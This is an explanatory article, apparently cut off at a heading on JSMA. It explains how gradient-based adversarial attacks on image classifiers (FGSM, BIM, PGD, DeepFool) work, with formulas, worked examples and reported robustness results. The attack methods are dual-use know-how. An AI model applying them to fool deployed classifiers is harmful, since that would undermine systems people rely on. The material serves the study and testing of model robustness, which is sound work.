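# Iterative gradient-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers and their other uses

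## What is an adversarial example, and how does one gradient step make one?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The term covers any kind of data, but much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration, in which a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a copy that people cannot tell from the original. In lecture notes from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, adding faint noise to a picture of a pig changes its label to "airliner".

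The difference between the altered image and the original is called the perturbation, and an attack is a procedure for computing one. Gradient-based attacks use the gradient of the model's error, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase that error. The simplest takes a single step, while iterative attacks take many small steps and recompute the direction after each one. Engineers now use them to test defences, train models and protect pictures, as well as to cause errors.

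### From pixels to a loss

A digital image is a list of numbers. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, with three colour values per pixel, the list has 150,528 entries. The classifier runs them through layers of arithmetic governed by constants called weights, and at the end it has one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

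$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model's answer is the first class. The loss measures how bad that answer is. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. Here it is about 0.41 if the first class is correct and about 2.41 if the third is.

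Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. This requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is another list of 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. An entry of +0.3 means that raising the value by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.0003, and an entry of −0.3 means that lowering the value by 0.001 does the same. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, produces the whole list in one backward pass through the network, which takes very little computation.

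### Norms, budgets and attackers

The perturbation must be limited, because otherwise an attacker could replace the panda with a bus, and the model's new label would be correct. Attacks limit the perturbation's norm, which is a measure of its size. Four norms are in common use, and the table applies them to two perturbations of an image with 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1.

| Norm | What it measures | All values move by 0.01 | One value moves by 1 |
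|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many values change | 150,528 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the absolute changes | about 1,505 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | ordinary distance | about 3.9 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | 0.01 | 1 |

The first perturbation is a hundred times smaller than the second in the ℓ∞ norm but about 1,500 times larger in the ℓ1 norm. The choice of norm therefore affects what an attack produces. Biggio and Roli note in *Wild Patterns* (2017), their history of the field, that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits tend to spread slight changes over the whole image, while an ℓ1 limit yields a few strongly altered pixels. None of these norms measures how visible a change is. The ℓ∞ norm, for example, gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel as to an equal change across the entire image, as Tanay and Griffin pointed out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016).

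The budget, written ε, is the largest allowed change to the image. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many programs divide by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1. A value of ε is meaningful only with its scale, since a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0–1 scale.

An attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In the survey *Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) define a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the trained model, including its weights, and a black-box attacker as one who sees only its outputs. Only white-box attackers can compute the gradient directly, but black-box attackers can compute an attack on a model of their own and try the result on the target. Biggio and Roli caution that every attacker knows something about the target. Anyone attacking an animal classifier, for example,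 knows that its inputs are pixels and that its makers trained it on pictures of animals.

Attacks also differ in whether they are untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong class, so the attacker raises the loss for the correct class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a class the attacker chose, such as "ostrich", so the attacker lowers the loss for that class. Targeted attacks are harder because fewer outcomes count as success, but with only two classes the two kinds of attack are the same.

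Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack at a given budget ε, and the attack success rate is the share of attacked images that it misclassifies. Suppose a model labels nine of ten test images correctly, but only three after an attacker perturbs all ten with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its robust accuracy is 30% and the attack success rate is 70%, although one of the seven errors was there before the attack. A tester who attacks only the nine images that the model had right would report a success rate of six out of nine, or 67%, for the same model and perturbations. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against a growing budget rather than quoting a single point, because a model that is more accurate than another on clean images may fail at a smaller budget.

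### Two discoveries

People were deliberately fooling classifiers before deep networks became popular. Biggio and Roli date the first work to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few chosen words could get spam past linear filters, which add up a weight for each word. Some researchers then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist such attacks. Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested this in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which was published in 2013 and put online in 2017. Their attack changes the input in small steps along the gradient that lowers the classifier's score, and moves it back within the permitted distance from the original whenever a step goes too far.

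They first demonstrated it on handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 grey images. The goal was to make a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, classify a "3" as a "7". The total change, measured in the ℓ1 norm, was limited to 5,000 grey levels on the 0–255 scale, or 5000/255 ≈ 19.6 on the 0–1 scale, and each step used 10 levels. The resulting image only weakly resembled a 7, but the classifier still labelled it as one. In a second experiment, on malicious PDF files, neural networks appeared much more robust than support vector machines because their score was nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled. The attack succeeded far more often after they added a term that moved the file towards known harmless ones.

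Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues came to the subject by another road. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that gave adversarial examples their name, they searched for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer. By Biggio and Roli's account they wanted to see what deep networks had learned, and they expected visible changes to the object or its background. For an image x and a target class l, they looked for the perturbation r of least ℓ2 norm such that the model assigns x + r to l and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. No one can solve that exactly for a deep network. They approximated it by minimising

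$$c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}(x + r,\, l)$$

with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, and searching for the value of c that gave the smallest successful change. On AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, this turned assorted pictures into "ostrich" with changes that were hard to see.

On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero with adversarial perturbations that had a standard deviation of about 0.06 on the 0–1 scale. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable. So the direction of the change matters far more than its size. They guessed that adversarial examples sit in "pockets", each extremely improbable but so densely scattered that one lies near almost every image, as rational numbers lie near every real number. They did not explain why training should produce such pockets.

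### One step along the sign of the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered a much simpler account a year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It begins with a linear score, w·x + b, in which each input value has one weight. A perturbation δ changes this score by

$$w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i$$

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and +ε, independently of the others. The attacker can therefore maximise each term separately, choosing +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. Each term then contributes ε|wᵢ|, the most the budget allows. If there are n inputs and the mean absolute weight is m, the score rises by ε·m·n.

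For an image with 150,528 values, a mean absolute weight of 0.001 and ε = 0.01 on the 0–1 scale, the shift is

$$0.01 \times 0.001 \times 150{,}528 \approx 1.5$$

No colour value has changed by more than about two and a half levels out of 255, which nobody would notice. Yet in a two-class model that converts its score to a probability with the logistic function, a shift of 1.5 can move the score from −0.75 to +0.75 and raise the probability from 32% to 68%. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.001 and the attacker changes each value by plus or minus 0.01, chosen by coin toss, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.004.

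A deep network is not linear, but over a short distance calculus supplies a linear stand-in. If g is the gradient of the loss L at the original image x with correct class y, then L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ. The same argument now applies with g in place of w, and the best perturbation for the stand-in is ε times the sign of each entry of g:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

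This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. In practice the attacker also clips any value that has left the valid pixel range. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the chosen class and subtracts the step. The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry because the ℓ∞ norm limits each pixel's change separately, so moving a weakly influential pixel by the full ε doesn't reduce how far the others can move. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best step points along the gradient itself, and weakly influential pixels hardly move.

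For logistic regression, the two-class linear model in the sum above, FGSM finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, because the loss always rises as the correct class's score falls. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after one FGSM step with ε = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. At the same ε, a maxout network, a type of deep network built from linear pieces, misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits from all ten classes, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A budget of 0.25 is large and plainly visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it was acceptable because MNIST pixels are almost all ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily. They needed much less on photographs, with ε = 0.007 in their best-known demonstration, against the GoogLeNet classifier. That value corresponds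 to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts pixels to real numbers.

### How much does linearity explain?

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Earlier researchers had guessed that extreme nonlinearity was the cause. Designers build common network components to behave almost linearly because that makes training easier. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit image along the FGSM direction and plotted the logits, the plots were piecewise linear, and the network kept misclassifying the image over a wide range of ε. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny, scattered pockets of the input space.

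Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) that one step is nearly always enough when a two-layer network has random weights. For an input of d values and length √d, the network's output and the length of its gradient are both around 1, and the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d. A step of roughly constant length therefore flips the output's sign, and the step's length relative to the input's shrinks as 1/√d. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to random networks with more layers. It also points out that geometric arguments about high-dimensional space can show that adversarial examples are everywhere, but not why a method as crude as FGSM finds them.

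This account has met serious objections when applied to trained networks. Tanay and Griffin observed that the perturbation's effect grows with the number of inputs, but so does the score if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution. A shift of 1.5 can reverse a score of 0.75 but hardly affects a score of 50. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the perturbations needed to fool a linear classifier looked just as conspicuous. They also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. Its images have noise in the left half and solid black or solid white in the right. The classifier learns to use only the right half, so changing its answer requires visibly changing the shade of that half. Their own explanation is that the decision boundary can tilt in directions along which real images hardly vary, until it lies very close to the data.

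The two objections show that linearity and a large number of inputs are not enough by themselves to make a model vulnerable, but neither affects the FGSM derivation. Researchers still dispute how much the number of inputs matters. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews some theorems showing that adversarial examples are inevitable for any classifier under certain assumptions about the data, and another showing that they are avoidable if each class occupies a sufficiently concentrated region.

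Newer work looks at how networks store features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere slightly. The interference stays small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make many small overlaps add up, much as the small weights do in the linear sum. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found in experiments that such overlap is sufficient for vulnerability, but did not show that it is necessary. The background section of *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still presents near-linearity as a primary factor. Near-linearity is also still the explanation most newcomers meet first. It is probably best treated as a good explanation of why one step often works, though it only partly explains why models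 are vulnerable.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the linear assumption most directly. It introduced a way to compute exactly where a network built from linear pieces bends along a straight line between two images, and applied it to the line from a test image to its FGSM counterpart. If the assumption held strictly, the line would stay within one piece. Instead it crossed many, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. The assumption could still hold in a weaker form if the gradient stayed roughly constant from piece to piece, but on average it differed from the starting gradient by more than 250%. The FGSM images in this test did fool the networks, so the first gradient gave a usable direction, even though it poorly predicted how the loss would change further along the line.

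FGSM has a practical weakness because it computes the gradient only once, at the original image, and then moves every pixel by the full ε. Suppose ε is 0.01, and raising some pixel increases the loss for the first 0.004 but reduces it after that. FGSM still moves the pixel by 0.01 and loses part of the increase. Bubeck and colleagues recall that networks trained on FGSM examples resisted FGSM to some degree, but attacks that took several steps and recomputed the gradient at each one still fooled them.

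## Why do many small steps work better than one?

Each step needs another forward and backward pass through the network to recompute the gradient, so a 20-step attack takes about 20 times the computation of FGSM, but it is usually much more effective. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked an ordinary classifier of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The classifier labelled 92.7% of clean test images correctly, 27.5% after FGSM and 1.2% after a seven-step attack. A copy trained on FGSM examples scored 90.9% under FGSM and 0.0% under the seven-step attack.

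### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced the simplest attack of this kind, the basic iterative method, or BIM. It begins at the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats the update

$$x_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_N + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_N, y)\big)\big\}$$

The expression in braces is an FGSM step of size α, with the gradient taken at the current image instead of the original. The clipping function then brings back any colour value that has strayed too far. If X is the original value on the 0–255 scale and X′ is the proposed one, the result is

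$$\min\big\{255,\; X + \epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; X - \epsilon,\; X'\}\big\}$$

With ε = 8, a value that began at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, and one that began at 250 must stay between 242 and 255.

Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1, so that each step changes each colour value by one level, and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. They chose this formula as a rule of thumb, meant to let the image reach the edge of the budget with a manageable amount of computation. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) rounds the number of steps down, which gives 2 steps for ε = 2, 10 for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. For larger budgets the formula gives ε + 4.

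BIM pushes the image away from its correct class without regard to where it ends up. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the resulting error is often a dull one, such as one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a targeted variant, the least-likely-class method. The attacker finds the class to which the model gives the lowest probability on the clean image, y_LL, and then takes steps that lower the loss for that class:

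$$x_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_N - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_N, y_{LL})\big)\big\}$$

The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so the classifier may label a dog as an aeroplane. The attack uses the same step size and number of steps as BIM.

### A worked example with two inputs

A loss with only two inputs is enough to show how a single step fails. Let

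$$L = x_1 + x_2(0.3 - x_1)$$

and let the attack start at (0, 0), with each coordinate free to move by at most 1. The gradient is (1 − x₂, 0.3 − x₁), which at the start is (1, 0.3). Both entries are positive, so FGSM raises both coordinates by 1 and arrives at (1, 1). The gradient at the start predicted a loss of 1.3 there, but the actual loss is 0.3. Raising x₂ helps only while x₁ is below 0.3, and the same step that raised x₂ took x₁ all the way to 1.

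Steps of 0.25 go differently:

| Steps taken | Position | Gradient there | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0.3) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.05) | 0.26 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.40 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.75, −0.45) | 0.64 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.7) | 1.00 |
| 5 | (1, −0.25) | (1.25, −0.7) | 1.18 |
| 6 | (1, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.7) | 1.35 |
| 7 | (1, −0.75) | (1.75, −0.7) | 1.53 |
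| 8 | (1, −1) | (2, −0.7) | 1.70 |

After two steps the second entry of the gradient is negative, so x₂ starts to decrease. From the fifth step on, the gradient would still increase x₁, but clipping keeps it at 1. The final loss of 1.7 is the maximum over the square. L is linear in each coordinate when the other is fixed, so its highest value is at a corner, and the other three corners give 0.3, 0.3 and −2.3.

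The budget divided by the step size, ε/α, is 4 here. Four steps would be enough if no coordinate changed direction, but x₂ spent two steps going up and two coming back before it could make progress towards −1. A coordinate that first takes k steps the wrong way needs ε/α + 2k steps to reach the opposite edge of the budget, so the number of steps should exceed ε/α, preferably by a wide margin. BIM's original schedule has only four steps to spare at both ε = 16 and ε = 128, so a colour value can take at most two steps in the wrong direction and still reach the opposite edge.

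*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar rule of thumb: an attack needs more steps when the budget is larger and fewer when each step is larger. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8/255 on the 0–1 scale, they expect a white-box attack with steps of one level to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. They also suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack success rate doesn't rise. Recent attacks allow more total movement relative to the budget than BIM did. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* uses 20 steps of 0.25ε, enough to travel five times the budget, and the loss levelled off before the last step at both budgets tested.

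### Three methods on 50,000 photographs

Kurakin and colleagues compared FGSM with their two iterative methods on Inception v3, a Google image classifier, using all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and budgets (ε) from 2 to 128 on the 0–255 scale. FGSM halved the model's accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then stayed almost unchanged until ε = 32 and slowly fell to nearly zero at ε = 128. BIM did more damage than FGSM up to about ε = 48, but larger budgets did not make it more effective. The least-likely-class method made the model misclassify most images even at small budgets.

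Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) gives exact figures for undefended Inception v3 networks on the same 50,000 images. The FGSM row comes from a network at an earlier stage of training, so its clean accuracy is slightly lower.

| Attack | Clean images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
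| BIM | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Least-likely-class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Accuracy captures only part of BIM's advantage over FGSM, which is about 10 percentage points in this table. In a separate test on 1,000 images at ε = 16, one Inception v3 network misclassified 65% of FGSM images and ranked the correct class outside its top five for 46%. For BIM images, the figures were 78% and 76%. So when BIM fooled the network, it nearly always pushed the correct class out of the top five, while FGSM often left it there.

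The least-likely-class method does best, which is odd because a targeted attack should be harder than an untargeted one. This is partly because the table counts any wrong label as an error, even when the image never reaches the target class. The two methods also follow different gradients. Carlini and colleagues point out that making the correct class less probable is not the exact opposite of making another more probable, and that targeting a class sometimes works better in practice, so they advise trying both. Neither 2016 paper explains why BIM levelled off with around a quarter of images still classified correctly, though the small number of spare steps may have contributed.

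Accuracy falls under FGSM at large budgets because the attack covers the picture with heavy noise. At ε = 64, it shifts nearly every colour value by a quarter of the whole scale. Kurakin and colleagues found that people could no longer recognise the images either, so the model's errors were poor evidence of its weaknesses. By ε = 128, an attacker doesn't need a gradient, because they can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, as Mądry and colleagues observe of budgets above half the pixel range.

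Iterative methods produce finer perturbations because a colour value can reverse direction when its gradient changes sign, as x₂ did in the example. Many values therefore end up inside the budget rather than at its edge. Kurakin and colleagues kept to ε ≤ 16 in their later experiments, including one with printed and photographed images, because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

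### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues described the attack as a standard optimisation problem: among all the perturbations that the budget allows, find the one with the highest loss. The usual method for large problems of this type is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Each round takes a gradient step and then projects the result, which means moving it to the nearest allowed point. The name says "descent" because optimisers normally minimise something, and here they minimise the negative of the loss. With Π for the projection, the ℓ∞ version is

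$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

Under an ℓ∞ budget, clipping each value separately gives the nearest allowed point, so BIM is PGD started from the original image. Under an ℓ2 budget, projection scales any perturbation longer than ε down to length ε. If ε = 1, for example, the perturbation (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).

The best direction for a step also depends on the norm. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) states the general rule, which is to compare all steps of the same size in the chosen norm and take the one that raises the loss fastest. For ℓ∞ this is the sign step, as in FGSM. For ℓ2, if g is the gradient and θ is the angle between g and the step δ, the predicted rise is

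$$g \cdot \delta = \|g\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2 \cos\theta$$

This is greatest when δ points straight along g, so the best step of length α is αg/‖g‖₂, the normalised gradient.

For the example gradient (1, 0.3), the better step depends on which norm limits its size. With an ℓ∞ step size of 0.25, the sign step (0.25, 0.25) gives a predicted rise of 0.325, while a step along the gradient with the same largest change, (0.25, 0.075), gives only 0.273. With an ℓ2 step size of 0.25, the normalised gradient step gives a predicted rise of 0.261, while a sign step shortened to the same length gives 0.230.

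Both rules discard the gradient's overall size and keep only its direction or signs. This helps because the gradient can be tiny where a classifier is very confident, and a step proportional to it would barely move the image. Mądry and colleagues also found that sign steps made the step size easier to choose. But the steps don't get shorter near a maximum. If the peak is 0.1 away and each step is 0.25, the attack moves from 0 to 0.25 and back indefinitely. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that the sign step can fail to converge even on convex problems, the easiest kind to optimise. Later attacks deal with this by adapting the step size as they go.

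PGD usually begins at a random point within the budget, which is its main practical difference from BIM. A restart repeats the attack from a new random point, and a tester counts the model as fooled on that image if any run succeeds. Random starts help when the gradient at the original image is misleading. Carlini and colleagues report that random starts can reduce the perturbation needed by 10%, and that earlier work found at least ten starts effective.

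A random start also raises the number of steps needed, because a pixel value that starts at one edge of the budget may need 2ε/α steps to reach the other. With ε = 8 and a step size α of 2, that is eight steps. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps when they trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples to make it more robust. The network's accuracy was 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a 20-step attack.

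### Do different starts reach the same loss?

A gradient method stops at a local maximum, a point where no small move raises the loss. A network's loss has many local maxima within the budget, and the method isn't guaranteed to find the highest. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ordinary networks and with networks trained against PGD. For each of several test images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points within the ℓ∞ budget, continuing each run until its loss stopped rising.

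For any one image, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with no outliers, but the runs ended at points about as far apart as random points within the budget. The loss dipped along the straight line between two of these end points, although it stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a single step along that gradient could not have found them.

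This is good evidence that PGD doesn't depend much on a lucky starting point, at least on these networks. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much larger losses could exist.

The experiment could easily have missed such maxima. If only one random start in a million leads to a much higher peak, 100,000 starts have about a 90% chance of missing it. Even a wide region can be this rare in many dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a region that covers half the allowed range of every pixel fills only about 10⁻²³⁶ of the space within the budget. PGD can climb into a region from outside, which improves the odds of finding it, but nobody knows by how much. The runs also shared one loss function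 and one step rule, so a weakness in either would have affected all of them.

Attacks from different starts can reach similar losses but have different outcomes, because a narrow cluster of losses can straddle the point at which the model's answer changes. On the robust MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained, with ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, 40-step attacks lowered accuracy to 93.2% with one start and 90.4% with 20. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a larger effect on a robust CIFAR-10 model. Lengthening the attack to 100 steps reduced the model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, but an outside evaluation that added 1,000 restarts reduced it to 52.9%. That evaluation used only 1,000 images, but the sampling error is about 1.6 points, so the restarts probably account for most of the drop.

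In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found networks on which the pattern does not hold at all. One was an MNIST model whose training penalised large logits. It kept 70.6% accuracy against PGD with the default 40 steps of 2.55 and a budget of 76.5 on the 0–255 scale. Accuracy fell to 39.0% with 200 steps of 50, and to 5.0% with 10,000 restarts. Plots of the loss around test images showed many local maxima. For some images, almost all the starts ended at a low loss and only a few found an adversarial example. Very small steps were a handicap here compared with steps of 50, about two-thirds of the budget, probably because they stopped at the nearest local maximum. A network trained on PGD examples behaved much more as Mądry and colleagues would have predicted, and its accuracy fell only from 95.2% to 88.0% under the same changes.

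An attack can also stop improving with more steps and still miss adversarial examples. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a group of CIFAR-10 networks with a reported robust accuracy of 48%. Tripling PGD's step size cut this to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. More steps changed nothing, so by the doubling test PGD had finished. Three repeats per image still lowered the accuracy to 7%. A different attack eventually reduced it to 0% by starting from a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong and working back towards the original.

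For small networks, an exact solver can find the true worst case. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) does this for networks built from units that output either their input or zero. It writes each network as linear constraints, plus a yes-or-no variable for every unit that could do either within the budget. Given enough time, the solver either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. For one MNIST classifier with ε = 0.1 on the 0–1 scale, it found adversarial examples for 4.38% of test images and proved the rest safe. Across all the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks tested, the solver found more adversarial examples than PGD, a strong gradient-based attack. PGD was most likely to miss them when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the budget, where few starting points lead to it. Exact methods don't extend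 to networks the size of ImageNet classifiers, so for those PGD can give only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

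## How do the iterative attacks differ, and which find the smallest changes?

PGD is a fixed-budget attack because it seeks the highest loss within a given perturbation budget ε. A run at ε = 8/255 can show that a perturbation of that size fools the model, but not whether one half that size would have been enough. A minimum-norm attack, such as the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues, seeks the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

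One run of a minimum-norm attack gives robust accuracy at every budget. Suppose it finds perturbations of size 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5 for five images. Robust accuracy is then 40% at ε = 0.5, because two of the five images need a larger perturbation, and 20% at ε = 1. These figures are upper bounds, since a better attack might find smaller perturbations.

The minimum-norm problem is also harder. It requires the model to misclassify the image, but the predicted class changes abruptly, so this requirement has no useful gradient for gradient descent to follow. Minimum-norm attacks differ mainly in how they work around the missing gradient.

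### The attacks side by side

The table gives the usual settings. Many software libraries let the user change the loss or the starting point.

| Attack | Goal | Norms | Loss | Step rule | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | fixed budget | ℓ∞ | cross-entropy | one sign step of size ε | original image |
| BIM | fixed budget | ℓ∞ | cross-entropy | sign steps of fixed size | original image |
| PGD | fixed budget | ℓ2, ℓ∞ | cross-entropy | normalised steps of fixed size | random point |
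| Auto-PGD | fixed budget | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | cross-entropy or logit-difference ratio | normalised steps, halved when progress stalls | random point |
| L-BFGS attack | minimum norm | ℓ2 | cross-entropy | general-purpose optimiser | original image |
| DeepFool | minimum norm | ℓ2, adaptable to others | logit difference | jump to the estimated boundary | original image |
| JSMA | minimum norm | ℓ0 | gradients of all logits | two values at a time | original image |
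| Carlini–Wagner | minimum norm | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | logit difference | standard optimiser, rerun for several penalty weights | original image or random points near it |
| PDPGD | minimum norm | all four | logit difference | updates perturbation and penalty weight together | original image |
| DDN | minimum norm | ℓ2 | cross-entropy | normalised steps, rescaled to a changing radius | original image |
| FMN | minimum norm | all four | logit difference | normalised steps within a changing radius | original image |
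| σ-zero | minimum norm | ℓ0 | logit difference plus a smooth count of changes | normalised steps, with small changes reset to zero | original image |

The three losses behave differently when a model is very confident. Cross-entropy depends on the probabilities, which softmax flattens near 0 and 1. If the correct class leads by 100 logits, the gradient of an untargeted cross-entropy attack is scaled by about e⁻¹⁰⁰, and a computer may round it to zero. Taking the sign of a zero gradient doesn't give the attack a direction to move in.

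The logit difference avoids softmax. For correct class y and logits z, it is

$$z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

The logit difference is positive when the model classifies the image correctly and zero at the decision boundary. The logit-difference ratio divides it by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the difference is 1 and the ratio is 0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 raises the difference to 100 but leaves the ratio at 0.5, so scaling up the logits alone can't weaken the attack.

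### DeepFool: jumping to the boundary

For a linear two-class model, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation has an exact formula. If the score is f(x) = w·x + b and its sign decides the class, the nearest point on the boundary lies straight along w:

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

With w = (3, 4) and a score of 10, the perturbation is (−1.2, −1.6), which has length 2 and brings the score to zero.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extended this to deep networks by repeated linearisation. The attack replaces w with the gradient at the current image, moves to where the linear approximation puts the boundary, and repeats until the class changes. In the two-class case, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. For example, for f(x) = x² − 2 and a start at x = 2, the first two steps reach 1.5 and about 1.417, close to the true boundary at about 1.414.

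The jumps in this example approach the boundary but never cross it, so DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02, which moves x from 1.417 to 1.405, just past the boundary.

With more than two classes, the attack estimates the distance to each rival class and heads for the nearest. If k₀ is the original class, it computes for every other class k

$$f'_k = f_k - f_{k_0}, \qquad w'_k = \nabla f_k - \nabla f_{k_0}, \qquad \text{distance} = \frac{|f'_k|}{\|w'_k\|_2}$$

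The nearest class need not be the runner-up. A class that trails by 4 is at distance 1 if the gradient difference has length 4, while one that trails by 2 is at distance 2 if that length is 1. For the chosen class l, the step is

$$r_i = \frac{|f'_l|}{\|w'_l\|_2^2}\,w'_l$$

An ℓ∞ attack instead steps by |f′_l|/‖w′_l‖₁ times the sign of w′_l and also uses the ℓ1 norm of the gradient differences to compute the distances.

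On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 norm, compared with 2.4% for the L-BFGS attack. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, while L-BFGS took more than 50. On GoogLeNet, the averages were 0.19% for DeepFool and 4.7% for FGSM. That comparison favors DeepFool, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single ε for FGSM on all images, large enough to fool the model on 90% of them, and measured the perturbations in the ℓ2 norm even though FGSM is an ℓ∞ attack.

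DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Each step moves toward the boundary estimated to be nearest from the current point, and the attack stops as soon as it crosses one, without searching along the boundary for a point closer to the original image.

### JSMA: changing as few values as possible

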